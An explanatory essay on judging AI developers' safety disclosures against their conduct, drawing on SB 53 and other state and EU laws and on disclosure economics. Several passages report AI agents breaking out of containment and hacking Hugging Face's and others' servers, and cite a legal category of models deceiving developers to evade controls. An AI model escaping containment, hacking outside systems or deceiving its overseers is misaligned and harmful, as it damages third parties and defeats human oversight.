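# Weighing what AI developers publish against what they do

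## Who judges AI developers, and what evidence they have

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also do most of the safety testing on those models. Outsiders learn about the testing mainly from the companies' own documents. They can also see how quickly the companies launch models, what goes wrong, and where the companies move money and staff. Both the documents and the actions are evidence of how a company handles risk, and they sometimes support different conclusions.

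Suppose a developer releases a model with a favourable system card, the document published with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. In the same quarter, another of its models breaks into a stranger's servers, and the developer launches its next model after only a few days of testing. An outsider might conclude that the card was just for show. Or they might attribute the break-in to bad luck, which careful companies also have, and the short testing period to better tools. These facts don't yet support either conclusion. For each piece of evidence, including the card, the outsider needs to compare how probable it would be if the developer were careful with how probable it would be if the developer were careless (the likelihood ratio).

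"Careful" here means that the developer finds the serious risks in its models, reports them and limits them. This is separate from how dangerous a particular model is. A developer can be careful with a very dangerous model if it knows the danger and keeps the model under guard, and a weak model may hurt nobody for years even if its developer is careless. So a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge is mostly information about the model. To judge the developer by that score, a reader would also need to know how hard the developer tried to get a high score and whether it would have published one.

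### The outsiders

Regulators must decide whether to open an investigation, seek a penalty or change the rules. They have public information and confidential filings, and they can demand more. In late September 2026, for example, the California attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of an inquiry into incidents involving the company's models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But regulators can lack the staff to use their legal powers. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only that same month (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

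Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models or check a developer's reasoning about them. They judge a narrower question, which is whether a specific claim holds up, such as the claim that a model cannot do some dangerous thing. They may get to use an unreleased model or read internal material, but on terms the developer has agreed to. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far they took part in assessing each new model, but it does not require a developer to give them access.

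Researchers and watchdogs assess AI developers using the public record and occasionally leaks, then decide what to tell a wider audience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists who can use such assessments: regulators looking for gaps in compliance, investors gauging their exposure, companies that build products on the models and may inherit the liability, and campaigners.

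People move between these groups and the companies they judge. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study of California's law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, had one writer who has since joined Anthropic, another who now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI.

### The documents

Three documents carry most of what developers publish about safety.

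The first is the system card. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, distinguished it from the older model card in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). A model card covers a single model, while a system card covers a whole system, often several models working together, and how it behaves in use. Developers now use both names loosely. OpenAI attached a system card to its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023. NTIA noted that the technical report withheld the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it and how OpenAI put together its data.

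No common standard sets what goes into a model card, and a developer can disclose less about a new model than it did about the previous one. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, giving 67% for one web collection and 4.5% for the code site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA complained that such differences leave readers unable to tell "obfuscation from unknowns", that is, whether the developer is hiding something or never found out.

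A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve companies published frameworks under various names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These are much vaguer than the form Stelling and colleagues recommend, which is a set of if-then rules. In that form, the developer first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and pairs it with a measurable standard for safeguards. If the model shows that sign, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they cannot, the developer pauses development or deployment until they can.

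A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose. It draws a conclusion from the kind of results that a system card mostly just lists. In its 2025 pilot report, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low, though not negligible.

### Chosen, incidental and compelled evidence

All three documents are *curated disclosure*, which is information a developer chooses, words and publishes about itself. *Incidental conduct* is what a developer does for other reasons, or what happens to it, that outsiders can use as evidence about its safety practice. Examples include a launch date set to beat a rival and a break-in by a runaway model. A *compelled record* is information the developer must produce under law or contract, with a penalty for falsehood or omission.

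Conduct is useful evidence because nobody staged it for the audience. Records that developers are compelled to produce are also useful, since developers cannot quietly leave them out. In practice, evidence is seldom fully unstaged or fully protected from omission.

When a company announces a launch delay as a safety measure, the delay itself is conduct, and the company gives up something by waiting. The announcement is publicity, since the company chose its timing and stated reason. An outsider can give weight to the weeks lost without accepting the explanation. Incidents present a similar problem because the public often first hears of one from the company's own account.

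Compelled records are also partly curated, because the company still drafts them. Under California's law, a system card can double as the legally required report, so one document may mix passages the developer had to include with passages it could have left out. Even the required passages only summarise assessments that the developer's own framework calls for. A developer can therefore limit what it has to report by choosing which tests to commit to, even if it can't choose which of their results to publish.

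California bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in voluntary blog posts as well as required filings. The ban makes outright falsehoods riskier for developers but does much less to stop them from staying silent. A subpoena comes closest to producing a fully compelled record, because the investigator chooses the questions, but the public may never see the answers.

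### What the law compels in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The table draws on the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

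| What a large developer must produce | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, which it must also follow | Always on its website; review at least once a year | The public |
| The changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| A transparency report summarising risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | At or before a new model's release | The public |
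| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other public bodies |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers may black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

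The act also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that retaliation played a part, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

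Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one, so the publicity of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The strongest duty on paper is to follow one's own framework, because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable. How enforceable depends on the promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they called it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Outsiders have already accused OpenAI of breaching the act. Because vague frameworks are harder to break, the duty gives companies a perverse incentive to write them.

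Incident reporting has a gap of its own. The act counts an event as a critical safety incident in four cases:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The act reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
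3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

A thief could therefore copy a model's weights without triggering the first case, as long as nobody got hurt. (The whistleblower chapter's definition also includes damage to property.) This gap mattered within the law's first year, when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the event fell below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the governor's earlier veto of a broader bill. Serious incidents may therefore have happened in a year with no reported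 critical incidents.

The public will not see individual incident reports, since the act exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents. The summary may show whether incidents are increasing across the industry, but it will be of little use for comparing developers.

Defenders of this design argue that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government gains the means to verify it. They concede that California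 still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. The duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is a far heavier penalty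 than California's. Under the Code, developers send their paperwork mainly to a regulator, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish the framework on a website.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a final amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened registration in autumn 2026, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

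Much of the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* matches California's word for word, including the narrow definition of a critical incident. Most of the differences make New York's version stricter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers pay the running costs of the state office, which can write new rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident. The amended act has no whistleblower chapter like California's.

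Neither state requires an independent check of what the company wrote, but Illinois will. Its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that makes large developers hire an outside auditor every year to examine their compliance, the first such state requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit and framework duties begin only on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Until then, an outside check on a developer's filings in these three states depends on the developer's invitation or on an official with time to investigate.

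## How to read evidence that the developer selected

An outsider who reads in a system card that a model passed a safety test learns both that it passed and that the developer decided to publish the result. How the developer made that decision can matter more than the pass itself. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much more.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

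The rule is simplest with odds. A reader who thinks a developer is as likely to be careful as careless has odds of 1 to 1. A reader who puts the chance of a careful developer at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The ratio is the probability of the evidence coming from a careful developer divided by the probability of it coming from a careless one. The economist Paul Milgrom used this form of the rule to define good and bad news in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Evidence is neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, which makes the ratio 1. A ratio above 1 is good news about the developer, and a ratio below 1 is bad news.

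Suppose testers try to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, and the model passes if it refuses every time. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a careful developer's model passes with probability 0.9 and a careless developer's with probability 0.5. A pass is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as likely if the developer is careful. A reader who started at even odds moves to 1.8 to 1, a 64% chance that the developer is careful. A failure is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, times as likely if the developer is careful, so it lowers the same reader's estimate to 17%.

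This calculation is right only if the developer fixed the test in advance and would have published either result.

### Putting the selection rule into the ratio

Now suppose the developer makes five independent tries and publishes one pass. The reader sees only that the developer published a pass, which happens unless all five tries fail. The probability of that is 1 − 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.99999, for a careful developer and 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.969, for a careless one. The ratio is about 1.03, so the published pass is almost no evidence that the developer is careful, even though the sentence in the system card might be word for word the same as before.

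If the developer instead publishes all five results and all five are passes, the ratios multiply to 1.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 18.9.

| What the developer ran and published | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One test fixed in advance: a pass | 1.8 | 64% |
| Five tries, one pass picked for publication | 1.03 | 51% |
| Five tries, all published: five passes | 18.9 | 95% |
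| Five tries, all published: four passes, one failure | 2.1 | 68% |
| Five tries, all published: three passes, two failures | 0.23 | 19% |

A complete record with one failure is better evidence of care than a spotless result that the developer picked. Readers who mark a developer down for every failure it admits, without asking whether its rivals published theirs, will reward companies that disclose less.

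Usually the reader doesn't know the selection rule. If the developer is equally likely to have fixed the test in advance or picked the best of five, the ratio for a published pass is about 1.29. The ratio can fall further if the rule depends on the kind of developer. If careful developers fix one test and report it, while careless ones try five times and report the best result, careful developers publish a pass 90% of the time and careless ones 97%. The ratio is then 0.93, so a published pass is slight evidence that the developer is careless.

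The example also assumes that the tries are independent, and real safety tests often are not. Five tests that one team wrote may share a blind spot. If the five always passed or failed together, they would amount to one test, and the ratio would be 1.8 whether the developer published one result or all of them. So overlap between tests makes a full record weaker evidence, but it also makes selection less harmful. Most sets of tests probably overlap only partly.

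In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the general problem using a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is in fact more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the box had enough features to choose from, he could make a buyer who took each such fact at face value believe anything he liked.

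The buyer does better by asking how strong a case the arguer could have made for an empty box. In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky said that the buyer's estimate should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop sharply when he stops, because the buyer now knows that he has nothing more to offer. The same applies when a chapter in a system card ends. If a developer with a large testing team and good reason to reassure the public offers only two easy tests on biological weapons, the reader can suspect that it had nothing better to report.

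One commenter on the post compared the problem to a game show. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides money. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching doubles the chance of winning. If he always opens door 2, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses. The contestant sees the same empty room in all three cases, and the right choice depends on the host's rule.

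The economist Robin Hanson commented that people really want to know which filters are typical in each area of life. For AI, that means finding out how developers choose which benchmark results to report.

Readers can infer more about unpublished results from graded scores than from pass marks. Milgrom analysed a salesman who has a fixed number of facts about a product and a buyer who has time for only a few of them. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each remaining fact is no better than the weakest one reported. Similarly, if a developer publishes the best three of ten scores and the lowest of the three is 71%, the reader can assume that the other seven were 71% or worse. If the developer instead publishes three passes, the reader learns nothing about the other seven results, because no result is better than a pass. In both cases the reader has to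 know that there were ten tests.

A developer can also select among evaluators. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers reveal quality, describes a result by Skreta and Veldkamp about credit ratings. When sellers can get several ratings and publish only the ones they like, the published ratings are too generous as a group, even if every rater is unbiased. An AI developer that commissioned three outside assessments and published only the most favorable would create the same bias. Readers therefore need to know whether the developer could have withheld an evaluator's report, even if the evaluator was independent.

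### The argument that silence should unravel

Readers can also be suspicious of what is missing. In 1981 Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, showed that under certain conditions this suspicion is enough to force full disclosure.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best by giving the true number.

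In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford University course, Smith shows the process step by step, using the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Each student may reveal or hide their average.

1. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, and employers treat them all as 2.9 students.
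2. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 now does better by revealing. The average of those still silent falls to 2.45.
3. Everyone between 2.45 and 2.9 reveals, the average falls again, and so on until only students with a 2.0 have nothing to gain by speaking.

Economists call this *unravelling*. In Grossman's version, it happens even if the seller is a monopolist with no reputation and no repeat customers.

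If the argument held for AI developers, every developer would publish everything, and the public could treat any gap as an admission. A law against lying, such as California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, would then be enough, and the duties to publish frameworks and test summaries would add nothing.

That isn't what happens in most markets. Dranove and Jin note that hospitals with high rankings often advertise them while average hospitals keep quiet, and that restaurants usually haven't shown customers their hygiene reports until regulators made them. The argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing, the seller can't lie, and buyers know the seller has the information and assume the worst when it is withheld. Milgrom acknowledged that these assumptions are strong. In his model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know",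 but no outsider can verify that about an AI developer's internal tests.

Readers may also fail to notice or question what a developer leaves out. Dranove and Jin cite research in which sellers can withhold information without being penalized because buyers don't notice the gap, don't understand the information or draw naive conclusions from its absence. Experiments have also found that people often judge undisclosed information too favorably. A regulator's technical staff might notice that a new system card leaves out a test that earlier ones included, but most people who use the model will not.

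Unravelling also requires buyers to agree on a single scale of quality, like the number of apples. AI safety covers hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and much else, with no agreed list of tests. A reader can't hold every missing result against a developer, because the list of possible tests is endless. Silence counts against a developer mainly when readers had reason to expect a specific result.

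### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* explains that this cost comes from competitors, employees or others using the information in ways that hurt the firm. When a firm stays silent, traders then can't tell whether it has bad news or good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost.

A simple example shows how many firms a disclosure cost can keep silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure costs 0.1 on the same scale, and firms publish if their quality is above some threshold *T*. Silent firms then have an average quality of *T*/2, so buyers value them at *T*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold gets *T* − 0.1 by publishing and *T*/2 by staying silent. These must be equal, so *T* = 0.2. A firm of quality 0.19 therefore stays silent, and buyers value it the same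 as a firm of quality 0. The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, so no firm publishes once the cost reaches 0.5.

AI developers often cite trade secrets to justify withholding information, and the excuse is better for some kinds than for others. Smith suggests asking whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. Rivals could copy a training method that makes models safer, so a developer has a commercial reason to keep even an excellent method quiet, and a reader can infer little from its silence. A good score on a standard safety test gives rivals almost nothing to copy, so a developer that has one would normally want to publish it. A reader can therefore be much more suspicious if the score is missing.

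Security redactions are harder to judge. Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure has the same cost whatever the news is, an assumption that Smith says is often criticized. For dangerous capabilities, the harm from disclosure probably rises with the danger. A detailed account of how a model helped someone plan an attack does more harm the more the model helped. A careful developer with an alarming result therefore has an honest reason to redact the details, but a careless developer can give the same reason, so the redaction by itself has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

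Readers can learn more by considering what kind of information was redacted. Publishing the method of an attack may be dangerous, but saying whether the model crossed the developer's own danger threshold seldom is. Security is therefore a weaker justification when a developer removes that conclusion as well as the method. California requires developers to keep the unredacted version, so an investigator could check whether the stated reason was true. Ordinary readers can't, but developers should be less likely to give false reasons if they know an investigator could check.

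Dranove and Jin mention two more reasons sellers may withhold information, and both could apply to AI. A seller with a good result today may hold it back for fear of having to publish a worse one next time. An AI developer might likewise avoid publishing a score if it would later be embarrassed to stop reporting it. Sellers may also all keep quiet about a danger that would put customers off the whole industry, as cigarette makers did even when some brands were less harmful than others. If every AI developer leaves out the same risk, comparing their system cards will not reveal the gap.

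### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Firms also withhold information that no competitor could use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information such as forecasts of annual earnings. His explanation was that investors can't be sure the managers have any information to disclose, so a manager who stays silent about bad news can be mistaken for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further.

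The model shows exactly how much a firm can hide. Let quality again run evenly from 0 to 1, and let *q* be the probability that a firm holds evidence of its quality. Publishing is free and firms can't lie, but a firm without evidence has no way to prove that it has none. A firm with evidence publishes if its quality is at least *t*. The silent firms are then a mixture:

- Firms without evidence make up a share 1 − *q* of all firms, and their average quality is 1/2.
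- Firms that are hiding evidence make up a share *qt* of all firms, and their average quality is *t*/2.

The average quality of silent firms is therefore

((1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*<sup>2</sup>/2) / (1 − *q* + *qt*)

Buyers value every silent firm at this average. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the average has to equal *t*. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

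*qt*<sup>2</sup> + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0

and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*

| Probability that a firm holds evidence (*q*) | Threshold, and buyers' estimate of a silent firm (*t*) | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When only half of firms hold evidence, buyers rate a silent firm at 0.41, nearly as high as the average firm's 0.5. As *q* approaches 1, the threshold falls to 0 and full unravelling returns, but slowly. Even when buyers are 90% sure that a firm has evidence, the worst 24% of the firms that have it can still profit by hiding it.

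For AI developers, the main source of doubt is whether they ran a test at all. Readers often can't tell whether a developer hid a result or never had one, as NTIA complained, and in Dye's model that uncertainty protects firms with bad news. Evidence that the developer ran the test raises *q* and makes silence more damaging. For example, the developer may have promised in its framework to run the test before every release, or reported the result in the previous model's card. If the new card then omits the result, the reader has good reason to think that it was bad.

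In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has evidence, but AI developers choose which tests to run. A developer that expects a bad result can skip the test and truthfully say it has nothing to report. Disclosure laws can make this worse. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that sellers who must publish whatever they find may investigate less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. A law that requires developers to publish test results therefore works better if it also requires specific tests.

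An outsider judging care, however, can be less forgiving than Dye's investors, who treat a firm without evidence as average. A careful AI developer looks for serious risks in its models, so skipping an obvious test is evidence of carelessness, whatever the result would have been. A developer that says nothing about such a test either hid the result or never ran the test, and both are more likely if the developer is careless. Having no evidence is a much better excuse when the test is new or very expensive and few developers could have run it.

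The timing of a disclosure can reveal that a firm was withholding evidence. In Jung and Kwon's model, when investors learn bad news about a silent firm from another source, their opinion of it drops, so evidence that was too weak to publish before becomes worth publishing. If the managers then publish evidence that things are less bad than investors feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Suppose outside researchers break a model's safeguards, and within a day the developer publishes months-old internal tests in which the safeguards did only moderately badly. The tests may be sound, but the developer had been withholding them.

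These models also predict that firms never volunteer bad news, but Smith notes that managers often do. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they wait. So when an AI developer publishes something unflattering, the reader should ask whether a careless developer would have published it too. If a journalist already had the story or a legal deadline was about to pass, almost any developer would have published it, so the admission is weak evidence of care. An admission about a problem that outsiders had no prospect of discovering is much stronger evidence.

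### Claims that nobody can check

Everything so far assumes that firms can leave things out but can't lie, an assumption that doesn't hold for much of what developers publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two groups: models of verifiable disclosure, which make this assumption, and models of *cheap talk*, in which people can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it.

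The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. The sender, in effect, divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth is in. The more similar the two sides' interests are, the more informative the messages can be.

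A simple example shows why the messages are coarse. Suppose a developer's true quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it wants readers to rate it 0.1 above the truth. The developer and its readers each dislike a rating more the further it is from the one they want. If readers believed exact numbers, the developer would add 0.1 to the truth and readers would learn to subtract it, so exact numbers can't be trusted. But two messages, "low" and "high", can work if the line between them is at 0.3. Readers then rate a "low" developer at 0.15 and a "high" one at 0.65, the middle of each interval. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers below the line prefer "low" and those above it prefer "high". If developers wanted a rating 0.25 or more above the truth, these two messages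 would stop working too.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, but is no more useful than babble if their interests are directly opposed. AI developers are in both positions at different times. A developer that warns a government about foreign hackers attacking its systems wants much the same thing as the government, so officials can learn from the warning even before they verify it. A developer that tells customers its model is safe wants them to believe it whether or not it is true. Careful and careless developers would make the same claim, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

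Many safety claims are too vague to be false, so a developer can make them whether or not its systems are safe, even where lying is illegal. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because it does not say what "best" means. "Our safeguards are robust" has the same defect. So does "we found no evidence of deception" if the developer doesn't say how it looked, since a developer that never looked could say it truthfully.

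A checkable claim names the version of the model, the test, the number of attempts and the score, so that someone else could show it to be wrong. Outsiders can rerun some tests on a released model. Checking others takes an auditor or investigator with access to the developer's records. The claim is stronger evidence if someone is able to check it and has a reason to. Even then, the developer may have published only the best of five results.

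Grossman also studied what sellers can do when quality is too hard to verify. They can offer a guarantee against an event that everyone can see, such as a car breaking down. A lawyer who can't prove their skill can offer to charge $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay anyone who breaks its safeguards, or to withdraw a product after a specified kind of incident. The promise costs more for a developer with weak safeguards, so careless developers have a reason not to make it. This method works poorly for rare disasters, because a careless developer may go years without having to pay.

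## When conduct says more than statements

A developer that offers a guarantee is still trying to persuade its audience. Historians, social scientists and lawyers have long given extra weight to evidence that people left behind when they weren't trying to persuade anyone. Each field has its own reasons, and not all of them apply to AI companies.

### Evidence that nobody meant to leave

The French medievalist Marc Bloch (1949) distinguished two kinds of historical source in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, published in English as *The Historian's Craft*. Some sources, such as chronicles and memoirs, were written to inform readers. Others are traces left by people going about their business, whom Bloch called witnesses in spite of themselves. *Marc Bloch's philosophy of history* (2020) lists ruins, inscriptions and place names among the traces he valued. According to Ginzburg's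 *Unintentional Revelations* (2016), Bloch considered the growing use of such evidence the most remarkable achievement of historical research in recent centuries.

Bloch accepted that accidental evidence could be false. Merchants lied in their letters, and medieval clerks forged papal bulls. But they lied to people of their own time and had no interest in deceiving later historians. AI developers live at the same time as the outsiders who judge them and read the same news. Once a developer expects outsiders to judge it by its launch dates, it may have a reason to choose dates that mislead them.

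Bloch also praised historians who read chronicles for what the chroniclers had not meant to reveal. The historian Arthur Marwick called such evidence *unwitting testimony*. *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony* explains that "witting" and "unwitting" describe the writer, so one document can contain both kinds. Suppose a system card mentions that outside testers used the model from 3 to 7 March. The developer meant to show that it had let outsiders in, but the reader also learns that they had only five days.

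Social scientists also worry that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. In *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), Eugene Webb and three colleagues collected ways to measure people without asking them anything. In their best-known example, a Chicago museum had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks or so, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. Visitors could not exaggerate their interest in the chicks to please a researcher, because they didn't know anyone would look at the floor.

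Worn tiles can have other causes, such as a position near the entrance. Webb and his colleagues therefore recommended keeping interviews but combining them with measures that have different weaknesses, so that an error in one is unlikely to recur in the others. A system card may mislead because the developer picked the results, and a short testing period may mislead because the new model is only a small update. If both suggest carelessness, neither of these explanations can account for both pieces of evidence.

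### Signals, indices and the price of an act

Governments also have to judge rivals that know they are being watched. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished *signals* from *indices*. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from convention, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers trust because they believe it depends on what the actor really wants or can do. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too burdensome or too integral to an actor's make-up to fake.

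An AI developer's conduct can be hard to fake, either because it is expensive or because it depends on the quality it reveals. Scrapping a finished model is expensive. How long a developer takes to notice that its own model has broken out of a test environment depends on the monitoring it really has. The company could lie about the time afterwards, but it could not have noticed sooner without better monitoring.

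Snyder equates Jervis's two terms with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose because detecting a break-out quickly may require very little sacrifice at the time. Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. An index is reliable only while observers are right about what it depends on, and an actor that knows which behaviour its rivals trust can try to stage that behaviour.

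In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a costly act is a believable signal. In his example, employers can't tell able workers, who are worth 2 to them, from less able ones, who are worth 1. Education makes nobody more productive, but it is easier for able workers, so an amount *y* of it costs them *y*/2 and costs less able workers *y*. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

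- A less able worker would gain 1 in pay from *y*\* of education and would spend *y*\* to get it, so they don't bother if *y*\* is above 1.
- An able worker would gain the same 1 and spend only *y*\*/2, so they study if *y*\* is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If it is below 1, everyone meets it, and if it is above 2, nobody does.

For AI developers, let *B* be what a developer gains if outsiders believe it is careful. An act separates the two kinds of developer if

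cost to a careful developer < *B* < cost to a careless developer

To show that a developer is careful, an act must cost a careless developer more than a careful one, and the gain from being believed must fall between the two costs. A high cost alone is not enough. Suppose a launch delay would cost either kind of developer $300 million. If a reputation for being careful is worth $200 million, neither will delay. If it is worth $400 million, both will, so the delay has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

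A delay costs a careless developer more than a careful one, even if both lose the same $300 million in sales, because the careful developer gets something it wants in return. If it would pay $150 million to have its safeguards finished before launch, its net cost is $150 million, while a developer that doesn't care about the safeguards bears the full $300 million. If waiting earns a reputation worth $200 million, only the careful developer waits. It has this advantage only if it uses the delay to improve the safeguards, so outsiders should ask what the developer did with the time.

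Comparing developers by the losses they accept can mislead when some are richer than others. A careless developer with plenty of cash may bear a $300 million loss more easily than a careful one that is short of money.

The political scientist Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), counts an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that the actor can't recover, or if it severely limits what the actor can do later. A developer meets the second condition when it gives an outside body the power to stop a launch, because it can no longer change its mind freely, although it loses no money that day.

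Words can also carry information, even when they are easy to say. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a government that threatens another country risks a breach in their whole relationship, so it has a reason not to bluff when it cares little about the dispute. Similarly, a chief executive can easily tell legislators that the company's next model may be dangerous, but the warning may bring regulation and frighten customers. But it may also advertise how powerful the model is, in which case a careless developer would be glad to give it.

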